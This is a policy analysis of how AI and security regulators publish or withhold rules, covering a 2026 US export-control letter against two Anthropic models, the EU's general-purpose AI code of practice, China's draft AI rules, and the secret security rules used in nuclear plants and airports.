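The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that BIS can use one to impose a requirement immediately, without the delay of notice and comment. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that they are fairly common and often come before a broader public restriction, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

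Lawyers disagreed about whether export law could apply to people who merely use a model online. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the government. On this view, export controls have always covered software and intangible technology, and they exist for things like frontier models, which have both civilian and military uses.

An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, was more sceptical. Under the export regulations, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export only if it "releases" the technology. Fable's users get answers but never see the weights or the source code, and BIS said in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology isn't a release. Commerce could reply that foreign companies can extract some of the technology by training their own models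 on many of Fable's answers, a method called distillation. The essay answers that people can also reverse-engineer finished software, with difficulty, yet the regulations don't treat giving it to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

The scope was another weak point. Lutnick relied on a regulation about military intelligence in specific countries, but he restricted foreigners from everywhere. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face and suggested that some of the models' answers might count as controlled technology if they helped people build cyber weapons. But he thought Commerce would then have to justify blocking all use, and that its justification would depend on how well Anthropic's safeguards worked. He also noted that in January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because it thought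 existing law didn't clearly cover it.

The essay also concludes that Commerce probably could not have used a published control on model weights, because BIS had rescinded the diffusion rule. But that rule was still formally in force in June 2026, so the government had a public control on model weights that it refused to enforce when it restricted two models by private letter. Enforcing it might not have helped much, since Anthropic's customers use the models without receiving the weights.

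### The statute's own comment requirement

Commerce also relied on a section of the 2018 export-control statute that covers "emerging and foundational" technologies. The section has two steps, and Lutnick cited only the second. In the first, the government runs an interagency process to identify which technologies are essential to national security. The U.S. Code requires this process to "include a notice and comment period". In the second, Commerce controls the "technology identified" in the first step, and may use interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

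The statute therefore allows a letter like Lutnick's, but on its plain wording, only for a technology that the government has already identified through a process that included public comment. The general exclusion of export controls from the APA doesn't remove this requirement, because the requirement comes from the export statute itself.

The three days between the launch of Fable and Mythos and the letter were too short for a comment period on them in particular, so Commerce would have to show that it had already identified a broader class of technology that included them. It did ask for comments on emerging technologies in 2018, and it listed artificial intelligence as an example. But *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, by the law firm Akin Gump, explained at the time that Commerce wasn't proposing new controls and wanted the public's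 help with criteria for identifying technologies, which isn't the same as identifying one. Commerce could also point to the comments on the diffusion rule's control of model weights, though it would be odd to rely on a rule it had disowned.

If Commerce can't show that it took the first step, the letter would have to rest on the military-intelligence regulation alone and would face the scope problem the Harvard essay identified. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that using a model online isn't an export. Because the letter was an export control, nobody could ordinarily sue under the APA over the lack of public comment.

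### The terms of the withdrawal

Commerce relaxed the restriction on 26 June by letting a group of approved organisations use Mythos. It lifted the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing it. Baran reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that Lutnick's second letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of either model, and work with the government on releasing current and future models. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the restriction if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed.

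These terms amount to a safety rule for one company, since they affect how Anthropic releases models it hasn't built yet. The two sides negotiated them privately, and the Atlantic Council points out that they leave the next company without clear guidance. Another developer might want to know how serious a jailbreak has to be before the government acts, or whether making the same promises in advance would protect it. Competitors also can't tell whether they are being treated better or worse than Anthropic, and neither can Congress unless Commerce tells it. The statute requires a report to several congressional committees at least every 180 days on actions taken under the section Lutnick cited, but the episode took less than three weeks.

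### What makes emergency action defensible

The government may have been right to worry about Fable. Officials will sometimes have to act on incomplete evidence against a company that disagrees with them, and a good emergency procedure has to allow for that. Most of what would have made the June letter easier to defend wouldn't have delayed it.

Commerce could have stated its real reason. The Atlantic Council wants the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspends a model that is already public. That standard seems too strict, since an emergency power is most useful before the harm starts. A written finding that serious harm is likely soon, with a description of the evidence, would be enough to let the company respond and let a court or committee judge the decision later. The finding should also justify the specific restriction. Evidence of a flaw in Fable's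 safeguards wouldn't by itself explain why Anthropic's foreign engineers had to lose access to Mythos.

Commerce could also have published the letter the same evening, leaving out instructions for the jailbreak but stating its legal authority, the scope of the restriction and the type of danger. Anthropic described the jailbreak in general terms within hours, so keeping the letter private protected very little.

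An expiry date on an emergency restriction matters even if the restriction ends sooner. The Atlantic Council proposes that the government tell Congress within 48 hours and that emergency orders lapse after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. The June restriction lasted only eighteen days, but Anthropic negotiated its commitments without knowing when the restriction would otherwise end. A fixed end date would have strengthened its position. Requiring new evidence for every renewal may go too far, because an unfixed flaw is still dangerous after a month. It would be enough for officials to explain publicly why the original evidence still justifies the restriction.

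Thirty days is too short for an interim final rule, because the public needs time to comment and the agency needs time to reply. Workplace safety law is a better model. OSHA can issue an emergency standard without prior comment if workers face grave danger, but that standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one, which OSHA has six months to issue. An AI statute could copy this and add that the emergency rule lapses if the agency misses the deadline. That would address the problem GAO found, because the agency couldn't keep its rule by ignoring the comments.

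A comment round makes less sense for a letter to one company, because most of the relevant facts concern that company's product. The public could still comment on the standard behind the letter, including how serious a jailbreak must be and how long a developer should have to fix it. Commerce could have proposed such a standard in July, when the case was recent and no model was offline.

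## Publishing in time to be used: the EU code of practice and China's draft rules

The European Union was far more open about its code of practice for general-purpose AI than Commerce was about the Anthropic letter. It published three drafts and took comments on each. But the final text came out on 10 July 2025, only 23 days before the duties it explains began to apply.

Those duties come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Developers of general-purpose models must document their models and have a policy for respecting copyright. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale cyberattacks. The Act states these duties broadly and leaves much of the detail to the code. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that signs and follows it can show fairly easily that it complies with the Act. A developer that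 doesn't sign must convince the European Commission, the EU's executive, that its own methods are adequate.

### Three drafts and a long silence

Article 56 of the Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the code, which would have given developers three months before their duties began on 2 August. The AI Office, a new unit of the Commission, ran the process. In July 2024 it invited people to take part, and it held the first meeting on 30 September.

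| Version | Published | Comments due | Days to comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | 14 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 19 |
| Final code | 10 July 2025 | No comment period | 0 |

The two-week comment period for the first draft, announced in *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), also included five days of meetings. The longer period for the second draft included Christmas and New Year. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), written comments were due on a Wednesday, but the groups on company governance and copyright didn't meet until that Thursday and Friday, so their members had to write their comments before they heard the discussion.

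The Commission had expected to publish the third draft in the week of 17 February, but Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that it came out about three weeks late. People then had 19 days to comment on the draft, whose safety section alone ran to 61 pages. After comments closed, the public saw no new version for 102 days.

### Who could take part

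Nearly 1,000 people joined the drafting process, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included developers, academics, campaigners, publishers and companies that build products on other firms' models. The AI Office divided them into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance. It appointed 13 independent experts to chair the groups and write the code. The chairs could adopt a measure even if most participants opposed it.

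Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, investigated the process with the German group LobbyControl. Their report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, describes ordinary meetings in which participants couldn't unmute themselves or type comments. They submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list of participants but didn't receive one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked people up afterwards to find allies. Campaign groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

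The Commission had promised to share minutes of the developers' workshops with everyone, but the campaigners' sources said it didn't. The chairs can't easily provide the missing information, because they signed a declaration that bars them from disclosing details of the drafting until July 2030 without the AI Office's permission.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier rejected the charge of favouritism, saying that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). The second claim is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own description of the developers' workshops. A better defence is that the Act itself treats the groups differently. It says that the AI Office may invite developers to help draw up a code, while campaigners, academics and others may "support the process".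 Developers also know the technology best and are the ones who have to follow the code. These are good reasons to hold separate workshops, but they don't explain why the other participants couldn't read the minutes.

Developers complained too. In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google said that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. That was true, but developers had their own meetings with the drafters, so the number of participants is a poor measure of each group's influence.

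The two campaign groups also complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, that the consulting firms helping the AI Office run the process had conflicts of interest, according to Euronews (2025). The lead firm, Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft on deploying its AI assistant. A professor of public management told the campaigners that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. Sources also told them that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, so the ties would matter if a summary left out an inconvenient argument. Publishing the comments in full would let outsiders check the summaries against them.

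### What changed between drafts

The second draft was 66 pages, nearly twice as long as the first, and set out commitments with more detailed measures under each. The third draft had 18 commitments, 16 of which applied only to developers of the most capable models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). The final code had 12 commitments, including 10 for those developers.

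Some changes closely matched what large companies had asked for. In lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained, Google and Microsoft used identical wording to argue that developers shouldn't have to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk. The third draft moved such discrimination to a list of risks for "potential consideration". It also no longer required developers to check the copyright status of datasets obtained from others, only to make reasonable efforts to find it out. As with the American studies of comments, the match doesn't prove that lobbying caused the changes, though the shared wording suggests that the two companies coordinated.

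Members of the European Parliament objected that the drafters were rewriting the Act by using a code to narrow what the legislature had agreed. In a letter reported in ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they called this "dangerous" and "undemocratic". A longer comment period wouldn't have answered this complaint about normative legitimacy. If a code may only explain a statute, the drafters had no authority to narrow the Act, however many people they consulted.

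The AI Office held its most private negotiations after the third draft. The publishers' association STM reported in *EU AI Act’s Code of Practice and summary of training content* that the office was talking to developers individually to win their support while key parts of the text remained undisclosed. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) claimed in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that leading American companies had exclusive access to the latest version, but didn't explain how they knew. However, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the companies invited to see the final version on 2 July, eight days before the public could read it. Other participants heard an overview on 3 July.

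It isn't clear that the private stage made the code worse. WITNESS, a human rights group, had criticised the third draft. Its response, *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, called the final version more balanced than earlier drafts, although the group still thought that companies' interests had come first. Outsiders can compare the third draft with the final version to see what changed, but they can't see who asked for each change or why the chairs agreed.

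### Twenty-three days

European companies were already asking for a delay. On 30 June, 33 startup founders and investors wrote that companies couldn't comply with rules that didn't yet exist "in workable form". On 3 July, 46 chief executives asked the Commission to stop the clock for two years. In their letter, which Pinsent Masons quotes, they noted that the duties would begin in August and the code "has yet to be released". Regnier replied the next day that there was "no stop the clock", "no grace period" and "no pause", according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*.

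*What a grace period for AI companies means* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 22 July, however, that the Commission had confirmed a grace period for companies that signed the code. Internal documents and private meetings had already revealed it. The AI Office also couldn't enforce the duties against any company until August 2026, or until August 2027 for models already on the market (European Commission, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025). These arrangements spared companies most of the harm from the late code, but a company deciding in early July whether to rush its preparations had only a public statement that there would be no leniency.

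Other documents came even later. The code was meant to appear with guidelines on which models the duties covered and with a template for summarising training data. LexisNexis reported on 10 July that the Commission was still reviewing both. The guidelines came out on 18 July and the template on 24 July, nine days before the duties began. Developers had to use the template whether or not they signed the code. The AI Office and the member states' representatives published their assessments that the code was adequate on 1 August, one day before the start date.

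In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Caroli and Uuk (2025) had little sympathy for the companies, arguing that the duties had been public for a year, the code was optional, and the strictest parts affected only a handful of developers, many of which had already published safety frameworks. This argument is persuasive when applied to a company like Google, which had also attended the workshops, but less so for a small firm that had adapted someone else's model and learned only on 18 July how the Commission would decide whether the duties applied to it.

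### How late standards postponed the high-risk duties

The AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or score people for credit. Most of these duties aren't frontier AI rules, but they show what can happen when a law depends on technical documents that aren't ready. The same problem may affect frontier AI rules, because the Act treats the code as a stopgap until a harmonised standard replaces it.

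A harmonised standard is a technical specification that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the matching legal requirements (a "presumption of conformity").

The Commission asked two of these bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023, over a year before the Act was published. The original deadline was April 2025, according to a timeline from the Council of the EU. The Commission later moved it to August 2026, when the high-risk duties were due to begin. The standards bodies projected that the first standards would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Adam Leon Smith, who writes about AI standards, attributes the delay partly to the size and diversity of the committee, which needs consensus.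 The Commission had also asked the committee to standardise methods in areas with no established practice.

The standards bodies normally hold an enquiry, in which national members and interested groups comment on a draft, and then a formal vote on the revised text. In October 2025, they decided to skip the vote if the enquiry went well and deal with the comments in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). As with an American interim final rule, companies can start relying on a standard before the standards bodies have dealt with objections to it. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcuts, which included a smaller drafting group for the most delayed texts, could undermine consensus.

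The first of the standards, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Under the original timetable, companies would have had three weeks to use it, about as long as developers had to use the code.

By then, EU legislators had agreed to postpone the duties through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law amending the Act. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says they did so partly to give companies the standards and guidelines before the requirements began. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices and toys. Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* notes that the law appeared only on 24 July 2026,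 nine days before the old deadline, so a cautious company had to keep preparing for that deadline until then.

The Commission first proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards. According to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the legislators instead chose fixed dates that apply whether or not the standards are ready. That seems the better choice, because if a late standard automatically delayed the law, companies on the standards committee could postpone their own duties by arguing for longer. But companies could face the same problem again in 2027, and in the meantime job applicants go without the protections the Act promised them for 2026.

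### Paying to read the rules

Europe's standards bodies sell their standards. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a shop page that sells the new quality management standard as a PDF. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, decided in March 2024, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether people should have to pay to read a document with legal effects.

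Two nonprofits asked the Commission in 2018 for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on the safety of toys. The Commission refused, saying that disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests, including their copyright. The EU's lower court agreed, but the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal.

The Court reasoned that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people must be able to find out what the law requires. A company may be free to ignore a standard, but it then has to prove in another way that its product is safe, which can be difficult and expensive. People may also need to read a standard to check whether a product complies with it. The Court therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure. It didn't decide whether copyright can protect standards, so the ruling gives people access to the text but not necessarily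 the right to republish it.

Once an AI standard has become part of EU law in this way, a researcher should be able to get it free from the Commission. The ruling does much less for people who want to influence the standard, because it concerned finished documents and didn't open committee meetings or require the standards bodies to publish who proposed each clause. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that the tech industry dominates the AI committees and writes the rules for its own products in private. The European Ombudsman has also asked the Commission how transparent and inclusive the process is. For a committee that needs consensus, the most useful addition would be to publish each draft free, with the objections to it, since a finished text doesn't show the stricter options that members rejected.

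### China's published drafts

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, often publishes drafts of its AI rules. It released a draft on human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as companions, on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The rules have been in force since July 2026. Its earlier rules on generative AI changed considerably between the draft and the final version.

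The regulator published that draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It published the final rules on 13 July, and they took effect on 15 August, which gave companies 33 days to prepare. That was ten days more than European developers had with the code, and slightly more than the 30 days American agencies normally allow.

Several of the draft's demands were nearly impossible for a language model to meet. Generated content had to be true and accurate, and companies had to guarantee the accuracy of their training data. The final rules instead required companies to take effective measures to improve both. The draft gave companies three months to retrain a model to stop it repeating a prohibited output, and the final rules dropped that deadline. They also exempted organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public. Chinese companies and legal scholars had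 criticised the draft as unworkable, so the comments may well have contributed to these changes, although the government was also eager to help its AI industry.

The final rules kept the draft's political requirements, which obliged companies to make their services uphold "core socialist values" and banned content that incites people to undermine state power. Companies could argue that a technical duty was impractical, but they could hardly object in public to the political requirements, because that would mean arguing that a chatbot should be free to criticise the Communist Party.

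The regulator explained the final rules in a published question-and-answer piece, but it didn't publish the comments or respond to them individually. Nobody could sue over this, because Chinese courts don't hear direct challenges to ministerial rules. Outsiders could compare the draft with the final rules, but they had little means of investigating the differences, because there was no independent press to ask who had won which concession.

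A published draft still does some good under these conditions. It warns companies about coming rules and lets engineers point out mistakes that officials want to avoid. Foreign researchers can also see how the government's position changed. But the regulator listens to comments only as far as it finds them useful. Users who want protection from the government itself gain almost nothing, because they can't make it respond.

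The EU code is closer to this than one would expect from the number of participants. Nothing in the AI Act required the chairs to answer comments, and few people could have challenged the code in court, because companies signed it voluntarily. The difference is that European campaigners obtained lobbying papers and complained to the Ombudsman, journalists reported on the private meetings, and members of parliament wrote to the Commission. None of them could force a change, but they made the Commission defend the process in public.

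### Testing whether publication came early enough

A rule can be published early enough for comment but too late for compliance, or the reverse, so the table covers the two separately for the EU code and China's generative AI rules.

| Question | EU code | China's 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| How long could people comment on the last public draft? | 19 days | 29 days |
| Could the public comment on later changes before they became final? | No | No |
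| How long did companies have between the final text and the start of the duties? | 23 days | 33 days |
| When did the last important technical document appear? | 9 days before the duties began | 198 days after |
| Did selected companies see the final text first? | Yes, on 2 July | No public record |

The technical document in the fourth row set out how to check training data and test a model's answers. A Chinese national standards committee issued it in February 2024, more than six months after companies' duties took effect. China's rules look timelier than Europe's only if this document is left out.

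How much notice developers need depends on what a rule requires. A developer can fill in a form in three weeks, but it probably can't hire outside testers, run a new set of safety tests and fix what they find. Drafters should estimate how long the slowest required task will take, count back from the date the duties begin, and publish every necessary document by then. The comment period has to end before that date, early enough to leave time for changes to the text. For a task that takes three months, the European code would have had to appear by 2 May, the deadline in the Act.

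## Deciding what to withhold: nuclear and aviation security

Some documents behind a safety rule shouldn't be public at any stage. A regulator that tests whether AI models can break into hospital networks may need working attack code, and publishing the code would help real attackers. Nuclear and airport regulators have dealt with similar problems for decades. They often had good reason to withhold details, but they sometimes withheld the rule itself too.

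### Sorting a rule item by item

Officials can avoid hiding too much by making a separate decision about each item:

1. List what the rule consists of, including the duty, the threshold, the reasons, the test methods, the results and the way to appeal.
2. For each item, write down who could do harm with it, and what it would let them do that they can't do already.
3. Publish the duty, the threshold and the appeal route, unless publication would cause a specific harm.
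4. Withhold only the operational detail that would cause harm. Announce that it exists, what kind of information it is, and the legal ground for keeping it secret.
5. Set a date or event for reviewing each withheld item, and release the item then unless an official can give a current reason not to.

In the hospital example, an attacker learns nothing useful from a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, the duty to test, or the address of the office that hears appeals. The attack code is dangerous to publish, and so are any flaws in hospital software that a model finds during the test. But a flaw is much less dangerous once hospitals have installed a fix, so the regulator could plan to release those results a few months after the fix comes out.

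A capability threshold is harder to publish. Suppose a model counts as dangerous when it can take over a certain kind of network without setting off an alarm. Publishing the exact test might reveal what the government's own defences can detect. The regulator could instead publish the type of capability and give the precise criterion only to developers that might have to meet it. Those developers could comply, but nobody else could judge whether the criterion was strict enough, so somebody outside the agency would have to check it.

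Officials often argue that pieces of information that are harmless alone can be dangerous in combination. The Supreme Court accepted this kind of argument in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), which concerned the agency's research into mind control. It let the CIA withhold the names of universities as well as researchers, because an observer might identify the researchers from their universities. The argument is sometimes right, but without limits it would justify withholding everything. Officials who rely on it should have to name the combination they fear. They could then usually withhold one piece and release the rest.

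### What the law lets an agency keep

An agency that withholds a binding rule takes a legal risk even if nobody files a FOIA request. If the law required the agency to publish the rule in the Federal Register and it didn't, it can't use the rule against anyone who lacked actual and timely notice of the terms. This protects companies from duties they weren't told about but does little for the public, because the agency can give notice by sending the text privately to the companies concerned.

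FOIA also stops agencies from withholding their "working law", the interpretations and decisions they actually apply, as internal deliberation. The leading case is *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975). Sears wanted memoranda in which the federal labour board's top lawyer explained whether to bring cases against employers and unions. The Supreme Court ordered the release of memoranda that closed a case, because they were the board's final decision on it. Memoranda that started a case could stay secret because the board had not yet decided it. If an agency wrote a memorandum explaining why it had no objection to an AI model's release, and that ended the review, the memorandum would closely resemble those the Court ordered released.

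An agency can't withhold a document it uses as working law by calling it informal. In *Coastal States Gas Corp. v. Department of Energy* (1980), the D.C. Circuit ordered the release of memoranda to auditors on how to apply oil-price regulations. The auditors had kept the memoranda and used them as precedents, although the department said they were only advice. However, the same court held in 2014 that the FBI could withhold a Justice Department legal opinion on obtaining telephone records, because the FBI hadn't adopted the opinion as its policy. A requester therefore has to show how officials used a document, which is difficult without seeing it.

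The ban on secret working law defeats only Exemption 5, the one for deliberation and legal advice. The other main exemptions have different limits:

- Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, which can include a rule. President Obama's 2009 order on classification prohibited officials from classifying information to hide lawbreaking or error, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. It also required them to set a date or event for declassification. Judges can check a classification but usually defer to the officials who made it.
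- Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects. That statute must leave the agency no choice, set criteria for withholding, or identify the type of information.
- Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from somebody else. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2019, a company no longer has to show that release would substantially harm its competitive position. The exemption may protect a developer's test results, but it is a poor fit for a threshold that officials chose themselves.

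For its AI framework, the government claimed Exemptions 1 and 3 as well as 5, so the working-law doctrine can't settle that dispute alone.

Under a general test that Congress added in 2016, an agency may withhold an exempt record only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm the interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. In a 2021 case about FBI agents who posed as journalists, the D.C. Circuit demanded a "focused and concrete" explanation of that harm and rejected general warnings that officials would become less candid. Agencies must also release the separable parts of a document, and since *Mead Data Central v. Department of the Air Force* (1977), the D.C. Circuit has expected them to explain why they can't separate the exempt parts from the rest. An agency that had sorted its rule item by item would already have most of these explanations.

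### The attack a nuclear plant must repel

Since 1977, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has told the owners of American nuclear plants what kind of attack their guards must be able to defeat. This "design basis threat" covers the attackers' numbers, weapons, vehicles and tactics. The NRC tightened it after the attacks of 11 September 2001, most importantly through unpublished orders in April 2003. Owners had until October 2004 to write new security plans and carry them out.

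The consumer group Public Citizen and a California group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, sued because the NRC had changed a rule without a rulemaking. According to Public Citizen, the suit became moot when the NRC agreed to conduct one. The NRC proposed the rule in November 2005, two and a half years after the orders, and finished it in March 2007.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) describes in general terms the attacks that nuclear plants must defend against. The attackers may strike from several directions, be willing to die, get help from an employee, or bring a bomb by land or water. The number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the exact weapons are in restricted documents. Withholding those details makes sense because an attacker who knew how many people a plant had to repel could bring more.

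The NRC received 919 comments and maintained that people could write useful ones without the restricted documents, which was partly true. Some commenters noticed that the phrase "one or more teams" might let a plant prepare for only one team. The NRC rewrote the phrase to cover both one group and several, though it recorded that it disagreed with the comment and that no action was required. It also added cyberattacks, partly because of comments. But people who wanted plants to be ready for 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on 11 September, couldn't find out what number the NRC had chosen instead.

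The legal status of the restricted documents is harder to defend. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they were unenforceable guidance, which it could revise privately as long as the changes stayed within the scope of the published rule. The NRC had also loosened that rule by changing "up to and including" certain kinds of weapons to just "including", which gave it more freedom to decide what attackers might carry. The level of protection therefore depended less on the published text and more on documents that could change without the public knowing. Campaigners called this secret rulemaking. The nuclear industry, which could see the documents, also wanted them made part of the rule so that it would have a say in later changes.

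The NRC approves each plant's security plan and tests its guards with mock attacks, so an owner would have been unwise to treat the details as optional. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in *Appalachian Power*, that pressure might have been enough to make the documents binding in practice.

In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009), the federal appeals court in San Francisco considered whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) could rely on information that the public hadn't seen. Judge Cynthia Hall wrote that earlier cases requiring disclosure had concerned general factual information, whereas the Atomic Energy Act specifically let the NRC protect security details. All three judges agreed on this point.

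The judges disagreed about the NRC's decision not to make plants defend against an attack from the air. The NRC had decided this partly because its own engineering studies suggested that a crash was unlikely both to damage a reactor core and to release dangerous radioactivity. Judge Sidney Thomas, dissenting on this issue, replied that this conclusion contradicted every study available in the administrative record, including some the NRC had commissioned, which found that some plants might not withstand a commercial jet. The NRC's engineering studies may have been better, but a court shouldn't have to take that on trust. It could have appointed an engineer with a security clearance to read them.

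Secrecy also hid how the NRC had chosen the details. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) reports that the NRC's staff sent a draft to the industry, other agencies and affected states in January 2003. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, objected to the size of the vehicle bomb and to several weapons. It said that defending against one of the weapons would cost each site $1 million to $7 million at first and up to $2 million a year afterwards. The staff reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and dropped some of the weapons. The NRC's commissioners then removed two more that the staff thought terrorists could plausibly use.

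NRC officials told GAO that the staff made its changes after further analyzing the intelligence. GAO didn't claim to have disproved this, but concluded that the process "created the appearance" of industry influence. It also found that the commissioners had no explicit criteria for deciding what a private security force could reasonably be expected to defend against. Officials said that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. This objection is weak because limiting discretion is the purpose of criteria. The NRC could have published such criteria without naming any weapons.

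GAO made this kind of separation in its own report. It wrote a classified version with the details and a public one without them, so readers learned that the staff had adopted the industry's figure for the bomb but not what the figure was. But GAO released the public version on 4 April 2006, six weeks after the NRC's comment period had closed. The NRC did publish its commissioners' votes on the final rule in its *Commission Voting Record* (2007), which lists four in favour and one, Gregory Jaczko, who disapproved of part of it.

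A newer proposal gives a better idea of how much the public can do with a general text. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026) proposed more flexible security rules and estimated that they would save $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years. The commission said plants would remain adequately protected. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns on nuclear safety, disagreed in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026). It objected that guards would no longer have to prevent some attacks that could release more radiation than the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and that owners could replace armed responders with local police. But it praised stronger protection for certain fuels.

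The group could make these points because the changes were in the public text. If the NRC had removed a weapon from the restricted documents, the group and others without clearance would not have known to object.

### The identification rule in *Gilmore*

On 4 July 2002, John Gilmore, a software entrepreneur and civil-liberties campaigner, tried to fly to Washington from two Californian airports without showing identification. Airline staff told him that the government required identification, but nobody would show him the rule. The government had sent the rule to airlines as a security directive and treated it as "sensitive security information", which is unclassified but withheld from the public.

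Gilmore didn't see the directive in court either. According to *Legal Documents*, Papers, Please!'s online file of his case, the appeals court in San Francisco ordered the government in December 2005 to file the relevant material under seal. Gilmore asked to see it, and that month the court amended its order to restrict the material to the judges. It ruled against him in January 2006.

Judge Richard Paez, who wrote the opinion in *Gilmore v. Gonzales*, found that passengers could either show identification or undergo a more thorough search. Airline staff had told Gilmore about both options, and he had seen a sign at a ticket counter telling passengers to present identification. The court held that this was adequate notice, even though he never saw the text of the identification policy.

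The ruling is reasonable as applied to Gilmore, who knew how to get on the plane. But the sign didn't mention that passengers could choose to be searched instead, so a passenger who read only the sign would have thought that identification was compulsory. Without the directive, passengers also couldn't check whether an airline was asking for more than the government required. The requirement itself didn't need to be secret, because the court described it in a published opinion. The government could have posted the same description at every airport and withheld only the search methods.

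Later in 2006, Congress adopted a form of review date for sensitive security information. It required the Department of Homeland Security to release the information on request after three years, unless it was still part of current security measures or the department gave a written reason for keeping it secret. A directive still in force can therefore stay secret indefinitely, so the rule helps historians more than passengers.

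### Body scanners and the wait for a rule

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began using body scanners for extra checks in 2007. The scanners produced a crude image of the passenger without clothes. In May 2009, more than 30 organisations asked the TSA for a public rulemaking. The TSA answered their other concerns but ignored that request, and early in 2010 it decided to make the scanners the main way of screening passengers across the country.

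The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) sued, complaining in part that the TSA had published neither the text of its scanner rule nor the date it adopted the rule. The complaint is quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*. The TSA's detailed screening procedures were secret, and the only public regulation required passengers to follow whatever procedures were in use.

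In *Electronic Privacy Information, et al v. DHS, et al* (July 2011), Judge Douglas Ginsburg held for the D.C. Circuit that the TSA should have taken public comments. The TSA argued that it was only interpreting its existing powers. The court answered that, under that reasoning, an agency with a broad statute could write an equally broad regulation and then "interpret" it to impose strict duties without consulting anyone. It also dismissed as absurd the idea that passengers weren't bound by the choices they faced at a checkpoint.

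The court didn't order the TSA to publish its screening manual. People could comment on privacy, radiation and whether the scanners worked without knowing exactly how officers operated them. The case therefore supports separating a policy from its operational details, as the NRC had done, and shows that secret details don't excuse an agency from consulting on the policy.

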